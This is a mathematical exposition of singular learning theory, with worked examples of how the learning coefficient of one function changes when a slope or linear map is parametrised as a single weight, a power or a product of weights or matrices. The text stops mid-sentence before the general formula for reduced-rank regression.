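# How the learning coefficient of one function changes with the architecture: worked examples

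## What a learning coefficient is, and why it is assigned to a function within a model

The learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, measures how complex a solution is for a given statistical model. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function, such as neural networks, mixture models and products of matrices. Classical statistics measures complexity by counting weights, but the count is misleading when some weights can change without much effect on the function. The learning coefficient is used instead in such cases. It equals half the number of weights in the classical case and is smaller when the solution is degenerate.

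*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) assigns a learning coefficient to the combination of a model, the true source of the data, and a prior, rather than to a function alone. The prior is the probability distribution over weights that a Bayesian starts from. The coefficient depends on the model through its architecture, the rule that turns a list of weights into a function. The same straight line can therefore have $\lambda = 1/2$ under one rule and a smaller value under another.

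### The loss gap and the volume around its zeros

Take regression with Gaussian noise. Inputs $x$ come from a density $q(x)$, and each output is $f_0(x)$, the value of the true function, plus noise of variance 1. The model has $d$ weights, collected in $w$, and offers $f(x,w)$ plus the same noise. The distance of a weight setting from the truth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average excess log-loss of the model over the true distribution. For two Gaussians of variance 1 this is half the squared distance between their means, so, as Aoyagi (2025) writes in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*,

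$$K(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \big(f(x,w) - f_0(x)\big)^2\, q(x)\, dx .$$

We call $K$ the loss gap. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the weights fit the true function perfectly on the inputs that $q$ produces. The values of $f(x,w)$ on other inputs don't affect $K$. We assume that at least one choice of weights gives a perfect fit.

In a regular model there is one perfect setting of the weights, and $K$ is a proper bowl around it. In a singular model the perfect settings may form a curve or several surfaces that cross, or there may be a single one around which $K$ is too flat for any quadratic to describe. The learning coefficient handles all of these by asking how much room there is near the bottom. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the weights with $K(w) < \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

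$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold or RLCT, and it is always a rational number. The whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. A smaller $\lambda$ means more room, and so does a larger $m$, though only by logarithmic factors. When $m = 1$ there is a reading in bits, which Lau and colleagues give: halving an already small tolerance takes $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the weights.

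Three loss gaps, each with a uniform prior over weights between $-1$ and $1$, show the sizes involved:

| Loss gap | Share of the prior with $K < \varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Share at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $w^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| $w^4$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| $u^4v^4$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}\,(1 + \tfrac14\log 1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/4 | 2 | 33% |

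(The last row is the area of the square where $|uv| < \varepsilon^{1/4}$, a cross-shaped region along the two axes.)

The same exponent also makes sense near one particular perfect setting, if one counts only the volume in a small ball around it. This is the local learning coefficient, and Lin (2010) proves in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that the global $\lambda$ is the smallest of the local values. Here is a one-weight model with two of them:

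$$f(x,w) = (w+1)(w-1)^2 + w\,g(x),$$

where $g$ is zero on the interval from 0 to 1, where all the inputs lie, and not zero beyond it. If the true function is zero on that interval, then $K = \tfrac12 (w+1)^2(w-1)^4$. Near $w=-1$ this is about $8(w+1)^2$, with local coefficient 1/2. Near $w=1$ it is about $2(w-1)^4$, with local coefficient 1/4. The global value is 1/4. (For large networks nobody can do this by hand, and researchers estimate the local value by sampling weights around the trained ones.)

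### Free energy and generalization error

The volume matters to a Bayesian because of the free energy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data before seeing them:

$$F_n = -\log \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw ,$$

with $\varphi$ the prior and $n$ the number of data points. A low free energy means that the model predicted the data well.

A rough argument shows where $\lambda$ comes in. Let $L$ be the average loss per data point of a perfectly fitting weight setting. Replace the sample loss of every other setting by its average, so that the integral becomes $e^{-nL}\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$. Weights with $K$ well below $1/n$ contribute nearly all of their prior volume to this integral, and weights with $K$ well above $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore about $V(1/n)$ up to a constant factor, that is, $n^{-\lambda}(\log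 n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n ,$$

with an error that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The step that needs real work is the replacement of the sample loss by its average, since the noise in the data reshapes the bottom of the landscape at just the scale that counts. Watanabe's theorem justifies it under a condition on the variance of the loss, which holds automatically when a perfect fit exists.

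A Bayesian predicts with the average of the model over the posterior (the prior reweighted by fit to the data), and the generalization error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to that averaged prediction. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, points out that the expected error is the increase in expected free energy from one more data point, minus the entropy of the noise. The free energy's $\lambda \log n$ term rises by $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n \approx \lambda/n$, so the expected error is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. For a regular model with $d$ weights, this is $d/(2n)$.

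These theorems are about Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that they do not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train actual networks.

### Four rules for computing λ

**Regular models have $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$.** Near a regular model's one perfect setting, $K$ is a quadratic bowl, so the region $K<\varepsilon$ is an ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions with axes proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. The steepness of the bowl affects only the constant $c$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives the simplest example, an output with mean $s\theta$ and true value $\theta = 1$. In that example, $K = \tfrac12 s^2(\theta-1)^2$, and $\lambda = 1/2$ for every positive $s$.

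For singular models, $\lambda$ is still at most half the number of weights, but there is a tighter bound. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, recall that $\lambda$ is at most half the codimension of the set of perfect fits. The codimension is the number of independent directions that lead out of the set, so a weight with no effect adds nothing to $\lambda$.

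**A normal crossing gives a minimum.** Suppose that in some coordinates $u$ the loss gap is a single product of powers, $K = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, and the prior volume element is $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|\,du$ times a positive function. Then

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

and $m$ is the number of coordinates that tie for the minimum. (A coordinate with $k_j = 0$ does not count.) The reason is that $\lambda$ is also the power $c$ at which the integral of $K^{-c}$ near the solution stops being finite. In one coordinate the integral of $u^{h-2kc}$ down to zero is finite exactly when $c < (h+1)/2k$, so the coordinate that fails first sets the value. For $K = w_1^2w_2^4$, an example in Lau and colleagues, the two candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, and $\lambda = 1/4$.

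The exponents $h_j$ usually come from a change of coordinates. For example, $K = u^2+v^2$ is not a single product, but substituting $u = s$ and $v = st$ gives $K = s^2(1+t^2)$. The factor $1+t^2$ stays between 1 and 2 for $|t|\le 1$, so it does not affect the exponents. The area element $du\,dv$ becomes $|s|\,ds\,dt$, so $k=1$, $h=1$ and $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$, in agreement with $d/2$. The same substitution with $u$ and $v$ swapped covers the remaining directions, and $\lambda$ is the smallest value over all such patches. Hironaka proved in 1964 that substitutions of this sort can bring any analytic $K$ into normal crossing form. Most of the work in the literature on exact coefficients is finding these substitutions for real architectures.

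**Learning coefficients add when $K$ is a sum of terms in separate weights.** If $K(u,v) = K_1(u) + K_2(v)$ and the prior is a product of a prior on $u$ and a prior on $v$, then the integral of $e^{-nK}$ is a product of two integrals, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Hence $\lambda = \lambda_1+\lambda_2$ and $m = m_1+m_2-1$. For example, $u^2+v^4$ has $\lambda = 1/2+1/4 = 3/4$.

For the coefficients to add, the weights have to be separate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the standard counterexample, $K = (u+v)^2$. If either weight is frozen at zero, the other has coefficient 1/2, but the pair also has coefficient 1/2, rather than 1, because both weights change the output in the same direction.

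**Squared coefficients may replace $K$.** Suppose the error of the model is a polynomial in the input, $f(x,w)-f_0(x) = \sum_j a_j(w)\,x^j$. Aoyagi proves that if the input density is positive on a region of positive volume, then $K$ lies between two positive multiples of $\sum_j a_j(w)^2$. This is because $K$ is a quadratic form in the coefficients $a_j$, and the entries of its matrix are averages of products of powers of $x$. The matrix is positive definite because no nonzero polynomial vanishes on a whole region, and its smallest and largest eigenvalues give the two multiples. A constant multiple only rescales $\varepsilon$ in the volume law, so $\lambda$ and $m$ are the same for $K$ and for the sum of squares. By a similar argument, the coefficients can be replaced by any other list of functions that generates the same ideal, which means that each function in either list is a combination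 of those in the other, with analytic multipliers.

Suppose the model is a line $b + wx$ and the true function is zero. The rule replaces $K$ with $b^2+w^2$, which gives $\lambda = 1$ for any input distribution that satisfies the condition on the density. If every input equals 1, that condition fails, $K$ is $\tfrac12(b+w)^2$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives a condition for this rule that is broader than squared error, namely that $K$ be the composition of the parametrisation with a function whose Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite at the truth. The threshold that Lin defines for a list of functions is $2\lambda$, so readers who use Lin's values need to halve them to get $\lambda$.

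### What leaves λ alone, and what moves it

A smoothly invertible change of variables in the weights does not change $\lambda$ or $m$, because near a solution it multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants. For instance, replacing $y$ with $z = y+x^2$ turns $K = (y+x^2)^2$ into $z^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For the same reason, replacing the prior with another does not change $\lambda$ or $m$ if both priors are positive at the solution.

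The second statement does not apply to Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice in statistics, because that prior is zero at singularities and so fails the statement's condition. Watanabe notes that a singular model with this prior has $\lambda \ge d/2$, so the degenerate solutions lose their whole advantage.

Architectures can differ by more than a smooth relabelling of their weights. Cubing a weight is invertible, but the inverse is a cube root, whose slope is infinite at zero. Multiplying two matrices has no inverse, because many weight settings give the same function. Freezing a weight is also more than a relabelling. For example, setting $y=0$ in $(y+x^2)^2$ leaves $x^4$, with $\lambda = 1/4$. In such cases the volume near a solution can change by a factor that grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and then the exponent changes too.

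Lau and colleagues therefore call the coefficient a measure of model complexity, in contrast to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. To show that the two differ, they use a model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, with the mix set by the eighth power of a single weight. The lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16 and the identity has a coefficient of 1/2, even though the lookup table takes a longer program to compute.

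### Same function class, or only a shared function

Two architectures can produce the same set of functions, their function class, by different rules. For example, a linear map can be written as one square matrix or as a product of two square matrices, and an exercise in the collection *Singular learning theory* is to check that the second form is "just as expressive" as the first. If $\lambda$ for a given linear map differs between the two, the rule alone is responsible, because the available functions are the same and only the way the prior is spread over them differs.

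Other pairs of architectures have only some functions in common. The zero function belongs to both $wx$ and $b+wx$, with coefficient 1/2 in the first model and 1 in the second. Both models are regular and have no redundancy. The coefficient is higher in the second because its class contains more functions near zero, and so more ways to be slightly wrong. When a tanh network and a linear model share a function, the function class and redundancy in the parameters both affect the difference in $\lambda$, which does not separate the two effects. These effects are easy to confuse in matrix products, because two matrices with a narrow middle layer can only produce maps of low rank. Using such a product in place of a single matrix shrinks the function class as well as changing the rule that maps parameters to functions.

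### Three things "Bayesian preference" can mean

People who work with singular learning theory often write that Bayesian learning prefers solutions with small $\lambda$. That sentence covers three different comparisons.

One comparison, model selection, is between two architectures that both contain the true function. They have the same term $nL$ in the free energy, so if the first has the smaller coefficient, the ratio of the probability it gives the data to the probability the second gives grows like $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$. Both learners converge to the same function, but the one with the smaller $\lambda$ has a smaller error, $\lambda/n$. A difference of 1/4 in $\lambda$ gives a probability ratio of 5.6 at a thousand data points and 32 at a million, up to constant factors. These constants depend on the prior and can be large enough to reverse the comparison in practice.

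Local learning coefficients can also be compared within one architecture, between solutions that agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) derives the ratio of posterior masses around two exact solutions and finds that the one with the smaller local coefficient gets a growing share as the sample size $n$ increases. For example, the one-weight model from earlier computes $g$ at $w=1$ and $-g$ at $w=-1$, both of which are zero on every training input. With a uniform prior, and the average loss in place of the sample loss, the mass near $w=1$ exceeds the mass near $w=-1$ by a factor of about $2.4\,n^{1/4}$, or 24 to 1 at $n = 10{,}000$.

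The data give no reason to prefer $g$ to $-g$. The preference comes entirely from how the weight enters the function, and it may well be wrong. The theorems assume that all inputs come from one distribution, so they don't guarantee the error $\lambda/n$ for inputs beyond 1. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* aims to remove this limitation. The coefficients also depend on the inputs, as *Patterning* (2026) stresses. If the true function is $g$ everywhere and the training data are extended to include some inputs beyond 1, then $w=-1$ no longer fits, and the loss gap near $w=1$ gains a term proportional to $(w-1)^2$, which raises the local coefficient there from 1/4 to 1/2.

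The last comparison is also within one architecture, but between solutions of slightly unequal loss, and it depends on $n$. The free energy of each solution's neighbourhood is $nL + \lambda\log n$, where $L$ is the minimum loss there and $\lambda$ is the local coefficient. Suppose solution A has the lower loss by 0.01 per data point and solution B has the lower coefficient, 3 against 5. B has the lower free energy as long as $2\log n$ exceeds $0.01n$. At $n=500$ these terms are 12.4 and 5, and nearly all of the posterior is at B. At $n=5{,}000$ they are 17 and 50, and the posterior has moved to A. The switch happens near $n = 1{,}460$. Watanabe describes such jumps as phase transitions and warns that they make it hard to diagnose whether a learning process is out of order.

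With enough data, a perfect fit beats every imperfect one, whatever their coefficients, so this third preference holds only at finite $n$. Researchers apply it to trained networks more often than the other two, with training time in the role of $n$. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses it to explain why some transformers approach a simple general solution (ridge regression) early in training and later move away from it to a more complex one that fits better. There is less support for applying the preference to training in this way. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its link to the stages of gradient-based training as conjectural.

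## A single slope written as one weight, a power or a product

The smallest model in which architecture changes the learning coefficient has a single number to learn, the slope $\theta$. The model is $y = \theta x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with $x$ scaled so that the average of $x^2$ is 1. If the true slope is $\theta_0$, the loss gap is $K = \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, so $K<\varepsilon$ means that $\theta$ is within $\delta = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of $\theta_0$. We can write $\theta$ as a single weight $w$, a power $w^k$ such as $w^3$, or a product $w_1w_2\cdots w_L$ of separate weights.

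Every weight has a uniform prior between $-2$ and $2$, and these limits affect only constant factors. Since $\delta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, a prior share that shrinks like $\delta^a$ gives $\lambda = a/2$.

### Powers

Suppose the true slope is 0. Then $w^k$ is within $\delta$ of the truth when $|w| < \delta^{1/k}$. This interval has length $2\delta^{1/k}$ out of a total length of 4, a share of $\tfrac12\delta^{1/k}$, so $\lambda = 1/(2k)$. This gives $\lambda = 1/2$ for the plain weight, $1/6$ for the cube and $1/10$ for the fifth power. The share has no logarithmic factor, so $m=1$ in every case.

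Now suppose the true slope is 1. Near $w=1$ the difference $w^k - 1$ is about $k(w-1)$, so the weights that fit well form an interval of half-width $\delta/k$, with a prior share of $\delta/(2k)$. The power has made the bowl steeper without changing its shape, and $\lambda = 1/2$ for every $k$. (If $k$ is even, $w=-1$ also gives slope 1. That doubles the share and leaves $\lambda$ and $m$ alone.)

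The difference arises because the derivative of $w^k$ is zero at $w=0$ but not at $w=1$. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* proves a general version for a class of polynomial networks. Under its conditions, $\lambda$ falls below its usual value when the derivative of the map from weights to functions loses rank at a perfect fit, but having several well-behaved perfect fits does not lower it. The note also uses Lin's bound that the local coefficient is at most $(d+r)/4$ for $d$ weights and a derivative of rank $r$. A single weight with zero derivative therefore has a coefficient of at most 1/4, which is the value for $w^2$.

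Rank alone can't distinguish the powers, because at $w=0$ the second derivative of $K$ is zero for both the cube and the fifth power, so a count of curved directions gives 0 for each. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, separates this count from the learning coefficient for that reason. The powers differ in how fast the loss flattens near the solution. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, gets this rate from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to a small change in the weights. For $\theta = w^k$ it equals $k^2w^{2k-2}$. If the Fisher information shrinks like $|w|^\alpha$, then $k = 1+\alpha/2$, and the direction contributes $1/(2k)$ to $\lambda$. The cube has $\alpha=4$ and $\lambda = 1/6$, which agrees with the interval calculation.

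### Products

With $L$ separate factors and a true slope of 0, the loss gap is $\tfrac12 w_1^2w_2^2\cdots w_L^2$, which is already in normal crossing form. Each weight gives the same candidate value, 1/2, so $\lambda = 1/2$, and $m = L$ because all $L$ weights tie.

Direct integration gives the same answer. If $w$ is uniform between $-2$ and $2$, then $-\log(|w|/2)$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of $L$ independent copies has a gamma distribution, and its tail probability is the prior share of the weights whose product is within $\delta$ of zero:

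$$\frac{\delta}{2^L}\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\frac{1}{j!}\left(\log\frac{2^L}{\delta}\right)^{j}.$$

The power of $\delta$ is 1 for any number of factors, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The highest power of the logarithm is $L-1$, so $m = L$.

*Math for AI safety* uses the two-factor case as its first example of a singular loss, because the perfect fits form two crossing axes instead of a point. The logarithm comes from the same geometry. At distance $a$ from the origin along one axis, the strip of good weights around that axis has half-width $\delta/a$. The strip's area between $a$ and $2a$ is the same for every $a$, because doubling $a$ halves the strip's width and doubles the stretch's length. The number of these doublings between the crossing and the edge of the square grows like $\log 1/\delta$.

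The exponent stays at 1/2 because a typical perfect fit has only one factor equal to zero. Near such a fit, the other factors are nonzero constants to a first approximation, so the model behaves like the plain weight. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the corresponding fact for products of matrices, where $\lambda$ is exactly half the codimension of the set of perfect fits. For single weights, that set consists of the surfaces $w_j=0$, each of codimension 1.

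At slope 1 no factor can be zero, so $\theta$ can replace $w_1$ as a coordinate, with the other weights left free. This gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m=1$.

| Rule for the slope | $\lambda$, $m$ at slope 0 | $\lambda$, $m$ at slope 1 | Prior share within 0.01 of slope 0 | Prior share within 0.01 of slope 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $w$ | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| $w^3$ | 1/6, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 10.8% | 0.17% |
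| $w_1w_2$ | 1/2, 2 | 1/2, 1 | 1.7% | 0.35% |
| $w_1w_2w_3$ | 1/2, 3 | 1/2, 1 | 3.8% | 0.27% |

The cube and the three-factor product differ only in whether the three factors can vary separately. Tying them together lowers $\lambda$ at zero from 1/2 to 1/6 (networks that repeat a weight in every layer do the same thing on a larger scale). *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* gives a mixed case, a network that computes $b\,a^r x^r$ from an inner weight $a$ and an outer weight $b$, for a fixed $r \ge 2$. Its coefficient is $1/(2r)$ at the zero function and 1/2 at every other function. The functions form a straight line on which zero looks like any other point, so one could not find the drop by studying the function class.

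Practitioners also use product parametrizations. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) makes a neural network sparse, with many weights set to zero, by splitting each weight into $D$ factors and penalizing the squares of the factors. For a given $\theta$, the penalty is smallest when the factors are equal in size. This minimum is $D|\theta|^{2/D}$, which has a sharp point at zero. The experiments concentrated on two to four factors, and using more than four did not increase sparsity. The learning coefficient does not explain the sparsity, because the penalty selects the single factorization of each slope that minimizes it, whereas a Bayesian adds up the prior probability of all factorizations, which gives zero only a logarithmic advantage.

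### What a flat prior on the weight means for the slope

All of these values have an equivalent description in terms of $\theta$ alone. If $w$ is uniform and $\theta = w^3$, then $\theta$ is not uniform. A small interval of slopes of length $d\theta$ corresponds to an interval of weights of length $dw = \tfrac13|\theta|^{-2/3}d\theta$, and since the density of $w$ is 1/4, the density of $\theta$ is

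$$\tfrac{1}{12}\,|\theta|^{-2/3}.$$

This is the pushed-forward prior, and it is infinite at zero. Integrating it from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ gives $\tfrac12\delta^{1/3}$, the same share as before. One can also put it into the rule $(h+1)/2k$ from the normal crossing formula. In terms of $\theta$ the loss gap is an ordinary square, so $k=1$, and the prior contributes $h=-2/3$. The result is $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac23) = \tfrac16$. (The rule usually has whole-number exponents, but the integral behind it works just as well with a fraction.)

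For the product of $L$ weights the pushed-forward density is

$$\frac{1}{2^{L+1}(L-1)!}\left(\log\frac{2^L}{|\theta|}\right)^{L-1}.$$

With two or more factors, this also diverges at zero, but more slowly than any negative power of $|\theta|$. So the product raises $m$ but cannot change $\lambda$.

A learner who uses the plain weight with the density $\tfrac{1}{12}|\theta|^{-2/3}$ makes the same predictions on every data set as one who uses the cube with a flat prior. In this one-number model, choosing an architecture therefore means choosing a prior over slopes. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) states more generally that rewriting a model in new weights changes nothing, provided that the prior is multiplied by the Jacobian, the factor by which the substitution stretches volume. For the cube that factor is $3w^2$. With a prior on $w$ proportional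 to $w^2$, the formula has $k=3$ and $h=2$, so $\lambda$ is again 1/2. Jeffreys' prior includes the Jacobian automatically, because it is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, here $k|w|^{k-1}$, and so it gives $\lambda=1/2$ at slope 0 for every power.

So the change in $\lambda$ depends on giving $w$ an ordinary prior, one that is positive and finite at zero. People set priors on network weights this way, which is why the rule matters in practice. But someone who treats the prior over functions as the real assumption could fairly object that the cube is no simpler at zero than the plain weight, and that using it just puts more prior probability on slopes near zero.

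Which form does better depends on the true slope. If it is 0, the cube gives the data a higher probability than the plain weight by a factor of order $n^{1/3}$, which is 100 at a million data points. With the constants for these priors, and the average loss in place of the sample loss, the factor is 83. The cube's expected error is $1/(6n)$ instead of $1/(2n)$. The two-factor product gains only a factor of order $\log n$ over the plain weight, and its leading error stays at $1/(2n)$. If the true slope is 1, the plain weight gives the data a probability 3 times higher than the cube does, because the prior densities there are 1/4 and 1/12, and more data do not change this ratio.

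A true slope close to zero behaves like zero until $n$ is large. For a slope of 0.01, the formula gives $\lambda=1/2$ under both rules. With a few hundred data points, however, the learner cannot distinguish 0.01 from 0, and the cube's advantage grows about as fast as it would at zero. The advantage stops growing at around $n = 1/\theta_0^2 = 10{,}000$ and settles near 7. Although the learning coefficient jumps at zero, the free energy at any fixed $n$ changes continuously with the true slope.

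### An odd power covers the same slopes

Every real number has exactly one real cube root. If $w$ can be any real number, $w^3$ therefore reaches the same slopes as $w$, and reaches each of them once. The function class is the same, and there is no redundancy either, since no two weights give the same function. (An even power is different, because it produces no negative slopes and so changes the class as well.)

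The coefficient still changes, because the cube root is not smooth at zero. The invariance proof in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) requires a positive lower bound on the Jacobian, and $3w^2$ has none near $w=0$. Near $w=1$ the Jacobian is close to 3, so the proof applies and $\lambda$ stays at 1/2.

Lžičař gives a version that also allows extra weights. The map from the new weights to the old ones need not be invertible, but its derivative at the solution must be surjective, meaning that small changes in the new weights can produce every small change in the old ones. The sum $\theta = w_1+w_2$ passes this test at every slope, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 with $m=1$. The product $w_1w_2$ has derivative $(w_2, w_1)$ and fails only at the origin, where the two axes cross and $m$ rises to 2. The cube fails at zero because its derivative there is zero. Failing the test does not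 by itself determine what happens to $\lambda$, since the product's $\lambda$ is still 1/2 at the origin.

### A reversal of preference

So far each architecture had one function to fit. When a model contains two solutions that the training data cannot separate, a change of rule can also change which of them a Bayesian learner ends up with. Here is an invented example. Let

$$f(x,\theta) = \sqrt2\,\theta(1-\theta)^2 + \theta\,g(x),$$

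where $g$ is zero on all training inputs and not zero elsewhere, and let the true function be zero on the training inputs. The loss gap is $K(\theta) = \theta^2(1-\theta)^4$. Both $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ fit perfectly, but on new inputs $\theta=0$ predicts 0 and $\theta=1$ predicts $g(x)$.

With $\theta$ itself as the weight, $K$ is about $\theta^2$ near 0 and about $(1-\theta)^4$ near 1, so the local coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The posterior puts about $n^{1/2-1/4} = n^{1/4}$ times as much mass near $\theta=1$ as near $\theta=0$, or about 32 times as much at $n=10^6$.

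If we now write $\theta = u^3$ with a flat prior on $u$, the solution $\theta=0$ sits at $u=0$, where $K$ is about $u^6$ and the coefficient is 1/6. The solution $\theta=1$ sits at $u=1$, where $1-u^3$ is about $3(1-u)$, so $K$ is about $81(1-u)^4$ and the coefficient is still 1/4. The posterior odds of $\theta=0$ over $\theta=1$ are now about $n^{1/4-1/6} = n^{1/12}$, or 3 to 1 at $n=10^6$.

These odds ignore constant factors. With flat priors, and again using the average loss in place of the sample loss, including the constants gives odds of 32 to 1 for $\theta=1$ under the first rule and about 10 to 1 for $\theta=0$ under the second, so the odds still reverse. The extra factor of 3 comes from the loss rising more steeply around $u=1$.

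The training data, the set of available functions and $K$ as a function of $\theta$ are the same in both cases. *Patterning* says that the learning coefficient determines which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives of equal loss. That is right for each rule taken alone, but the posterior favours $g$ under the plain weight and zero under the cube. Which rule gives the right behaviour on new inputs therefore depends on whether $g$ or zero is intended there.

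A power can also favour a solution other than zero. With $\theta = 1+u^3$, the cube is flat at $u=0$, where $\theta=1$, so the coefficient of that solution drops to 1/12, while that of $\theta=0$ stays at 1/2. The odds for $\theta=1$ over $\theta=0$ are then about $n^{5/12}$, or 316 to 1 at a million data points. A modeller can therefore favour either solution by choosing a rule that is flat there.

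Products instead leave $\lambda$ at 1/2 for $\theta=0$ and at 1/4 for $\theta=1$, so with enough data the posterior favours $\theta=1$ for any number of factors. However, the logarithms can make the amount of data needed very large. With each factor uniform between $-2$ and $2$ and $n=10^6$, the odds for $\theta=1$ fall from 32 to 1 with one factor to about 5 to 1 with two and 1.4 to 1 with three. With four factors the posterior favours $\theta=0$ by nearly 2 to 1, contrary to the ranking by $\lambda$, and it takes about a hundred million data points before the odds are even.

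## A linear map written as a product of two matrices

A linear map from $M$ inputs to $N$ outputs can be written as one $N\times M$ matrix, $y = Wx$, or as a product of two, $y = BAx$, where $A$ is $H\times M$ and $B$ is $N\times H$. The product is a two-layer network with $H$ hidden units and no activation functions. Statisticians call it reduced-rank regression, because $BA$ can have rank at most $H$. If $H$ is at least the smaller of $M$ and $N$, this limit excludes no linear map, so both architectures have the same function class. The two-factor slope $w_1w_2$ is the case $M=N=H=1$.

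Let $W_0$ be the true map and $r$ its rank. In *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, Kurumadani (2024) writes the loss gap $K$ as half the average of $\|(BA-W_0)x\|^2$ and shows that it is zero exactly when $BA=W_0$, provided that no input is a linear combination of the others. Under that condition, a lemma used in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) lets us replace $K$ with $\|BA-W_0\|^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the difference. For a single matrix $W$, the same step gives $\|W-W_0\|^2$, which is a sum of $MN$ squares, one for each weight, so $\lambda = MN/2$ and $m=1$ for every true map.

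### The 2-by-2 zero map by hand

Take $M=N=H=2$ and $W_0=0$. The single matrix has $\lambda=2$. The product has eight weights, and $K$ behaves like $\|BA\|^2$.

Suppose first that $A=0$ and $B$ is invertible. Near such a point, the four entries of $C=BA$ can replace the entries of $A$ as coordinates, since $A=B^{-1}C$. The loss gap is then $\|C\|^2$, a sum of four squares, so the local coefficient is 2. By the same argument, it is also 2 when $B=0$ and $A$ is invertible.

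There are also perfect fits in which neither matrix is zero. For example, $A$ may send every input into the second hidden unit while $B$ uses only the first. Both matrices have rank 1 and their product is zero. To find the local coefficient, suppose that the top-left entry $b_{11}$ of $B$ is not zero. Row and column elimination then gives

$$B = P\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\beta\end{pmatrix}Q,\qquad \beta = b_{22}-\frac{b_{21}b_{12}}{b_{11}},$$

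where $P$ and $Q$ are invertible and vary smoothly with $B$. The factor $P$ changes $\|BA\|^2$ only by bounded factors, so it can go. The entries of $QA$ can replace those of $A$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two rows of $QA$, the loss gap becomes

$$\|a_1\|^2+\beta^2\|a_2\|^2 .$$

At a rank-1 pair, $a_1=0$ and $\beta=0$, but $a_2\neq 0$. The factor $\|a_2\|^2$ is close to a positive constant nearby, so three squares remain (two from $a_1$, one from $\beta$) and the local coefficient is 3/2.

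No other pair of matrices with zero product gives a coefficient below 3/2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list six kinds of such 2-by-2 pairs, sorted by rank, and the formula above covers most of them. If $A=0$ and $B$ has rank 1, then $\|a_1\|^2$ contributes 1 and $\beta^2\|a_2\|^2$ contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1, so the total is again 3/2. The case where $B=0$ and $A$ has rank 1 follows by transposing. When both matrices are zero, $K$ has degree 4 in the eight weights. Pulling out a common scale gives the candidate $8/4=2$, and the remaining directions give 3/2 as before. So the network has $\lambda=3/2$ and $m=1$ for the zero map, compared with $\lambda=2$ for the single matrix.

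This network therefore computes the zero function at some weight settings with local coefficient 2 and at others with local coefficient 3/2. Up to a constant factor, the posterior puts about $n^{1/2}$ times as much mass near the second group, or a thousand times as much at a million data points. Unlike in the earlier one-weight examples, this difference in mass does not affect predictions for new inputs, because both groups output zero everywhere.

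### The general formula

Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found $\lambda$ for all sizes and ranks in 2005. Their result is easiest to follow by counting conditions, because $\lambda$ is half the codimension of the set of perfect fits.

Start with the zero map and suppose that $A$ has rank $s$. The $H\times M$ matrices of rank $s$ have codimension $(H-s)(M-s)$. $B$ must also be zero on the $s$ hidden directions that $A$ reaches, which is $Ns$ further conditions. The cheapest choice of $s$ determines $\lambda$. If the true map has rank $r$, then $r$ hidden directions carry it, at a cost of $r(M+N-r)$ conditions, the dimension of the set of rank-$r$ matrices. What remains is a zero-map problem with $r$ fewer inputs, hidden units and outputs. Altogether,

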